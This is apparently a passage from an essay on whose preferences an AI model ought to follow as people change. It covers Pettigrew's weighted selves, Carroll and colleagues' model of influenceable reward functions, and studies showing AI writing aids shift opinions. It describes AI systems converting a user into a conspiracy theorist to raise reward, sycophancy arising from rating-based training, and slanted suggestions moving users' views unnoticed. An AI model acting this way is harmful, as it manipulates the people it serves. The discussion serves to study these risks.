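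Neither argument gives an assistant a reason to overrule Mara about dinner. Dworkin defends the earlier statement only when no competent decision has replaced it, and Mara is competent. The same reasoning applies to the user who wants fast food, unless a craving counts as a loss of competence. In the midnight resignation case, the assistant can wait until morning and ask again.

### Giving every self a vote

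The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to avoid picking one preference as the winner. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to make a joint decision. Each self i assigns a value u_i(o) to an outcome o, and the person should choose by the weighted average

U(o) = Σ w_i u_i(o),

where the weights w_i add up to 1. In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and training as a conservation officer, and expects her values to change to suit whichever job she takes. Suppose her selves value the two careers as follows.

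| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 2 | 6 |
| Present self | 5 | 6 |
| Future self in that job | 9 | 7 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

Aneri should choose conservation if her present preferences get more weight, and the police if her future ones do. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting these weights. That is reasonable when Aneri is choosing for herself, but an assistant choosing for her would need a source for the weights, and her record of past choices doesn't contain them. In Margo's case, Dworkin and Dresser would be disagreeing about how much weight her past self deserves.

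Averaging also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another, which philosophers dispute. The police career scores well partly because the job would turn Aneri into someone who likes it. An assistant that maximised this average and could affect what she became might raise the score by making her easier to please.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse that possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the world is in a state s and the person is in a *cognitive state* θ, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes an action a, the function

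T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which evaluations count.

In one of their examples, Bob at first wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal.

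| | Bob as he was | Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step. Leaving him alone yields 10n over n steps. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100n − 200. That total is larger once n reaches 3, and over ten steps it is 800 against 100, so the best policy is to convert him. If the final Bob judges the whole sequence, the ten-step totals are 1,000 for converting him and 100 for leaving him alone, and converting him is the best policy even when there is only one step. If the original Bob judges, the ten-step totals are −1,000 and 100, so the system leaves him alone.

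Judging outcomes by Bob's original preferences fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns them. The system would then keep him one, and would pull him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. If his original ambition is the standard, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there.

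They compare eight notions of alignment in all.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
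| The person as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Also pushes Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people improve on that development |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Serves clickbait, which pleases at once and disappoints later |
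| One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose the self |
| Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | A single objecting self can block any action |

Some existing methods resemble the riskier rows of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to judging each moment by the preferences the person has then. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies is similar to judging by the preferences they have at the end, and this similarity is one way to understand sycophancy.

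Carroll and colleagues devised the last notion to permit good influence. A policy π passes if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, according to every θ the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for all θ.

The system then picks a policy from those that pass, such that no other would be better for one self without being worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. It also rules out having Diana's AI trainer nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is on the couch scrolling through her phone, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges.

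Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only the rewards and how the person changes must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. This seems to be the paper's strongest argument, because it applies even to formulas nobody has thought of yet. One can reply that the cases differ in how the change comes about and whether the person would accept being changed that way, and that the model omits both. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, and suggest letting people express preferences about changes in their preferences. But the original Bob and the converted Bob might disagree about those changes too.

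A sceptic could also say that the original Bob should have objected more strongly. If he rated conversion at −10,000, ten steps would not outweigh it. But the converted Bob could raise his numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Imitators without an aim

An assistant can change Mara's preferences even if its training doesn't reward this. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing, so side effects count as influence. A forum post, *AI models inherently alter “human values”*, describes a hypothetical video service that knows exactly what Gail liked before signing up and recommends only that. After three months, her mild interest in archery has become an obsession, and she finds the ukulele covers she used to like grating. The recommendations changed Gail's tastes even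 though each one matched her original tastes. A friend's suggestions could do the same, as the post notes, so the example doesn't show that such influence is bad.

Imitation adds a feedback loop. Developers train a pure imitator only to write what Mara would write. When she accepts a draft, it goes into her record as her own statement, and the next version of the imitator learns from it.

People readily accept such drafts. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or finished paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they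 thought it expressed their opinion better. Yet other people who read both versions, without knowing which was which, judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI helped. Most writers said they did not want that, but warning them about it did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI version.

A small bias like this can grow in the record. Let s₀ be how extreme Mara's messages are when she writes alone, a the share of messages that the assistant drafts, and d how much more extreme its drafts are than the messages it learned from. If developers retrain it each year on the past year's messages, the average goes from s_n to

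s_{n+1} = (1 − a)s₀ + a(s_n + d),

and it eventually settles at s₀ + ad/(1 − a). With d at 4.5, the record ends up 4.5 points too extreme if the assistant drafts half her messages, and 40.5 points too extreme if it drafts nine in ten. Mara's own opinions have not moved at all in this calculation.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because d is unlikely to stay constant. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem 18.3 points more confident if they had seemed unsure of themselves, but only 2.6 points more if they had already seemed confident. They also used general-purpose chatbots, and an imitator trained on Mara's own messages might distort her views less. They did not retrain a model on the accepted drafts.

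### Whether suggestions change opinions

Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across but didn't test whether they changed their minds. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) measured writers' own opinions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about public issues while an AI suggested sentence completions that the researchers had slanted to one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

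A survey afterwards found that participants' opinions had moved towards the view the AI's suggestions favoured. Most participants did not notice the slant or its effect on them. Similar suggestions shown as fixed text shifted opinions less, so the information in them does not fully explain the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when they warned people about the bias, either before or after they wrote.

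*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with AI. Writers often read suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the suggested ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

People also defer to AI on simpler judgements. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answers on about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. This is weaker evidence about preferences, because people can reasonably change their minds about a perceptual question if the AI seems reliable.

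The autocomplete experiments are good evidence that slanted suggestions can shift opinions at least briefly, but they did not test an imitator. Mara's imitator would be slanted towards what she used to think. If the effect carries over, the imitator would pull her back towards her old opinions just as she was forming new ones, and she might then sincerely confirm that the old record was right. Her view of the tram would probably be more vulnerable than her love of the Thai place. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

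Developers could label the assistant's drafts and train the next version only on what Mara wrote alone. That would keep the assistant from learning from its own drafts, but its suggestions might still change her opinions, because she would still read them and might not notice their influence. The assistant could measure this effect by sometimes offering no suggestions and comparing what she writes with and without them. This comparison would miss any change that lasts after the suggestions stop.
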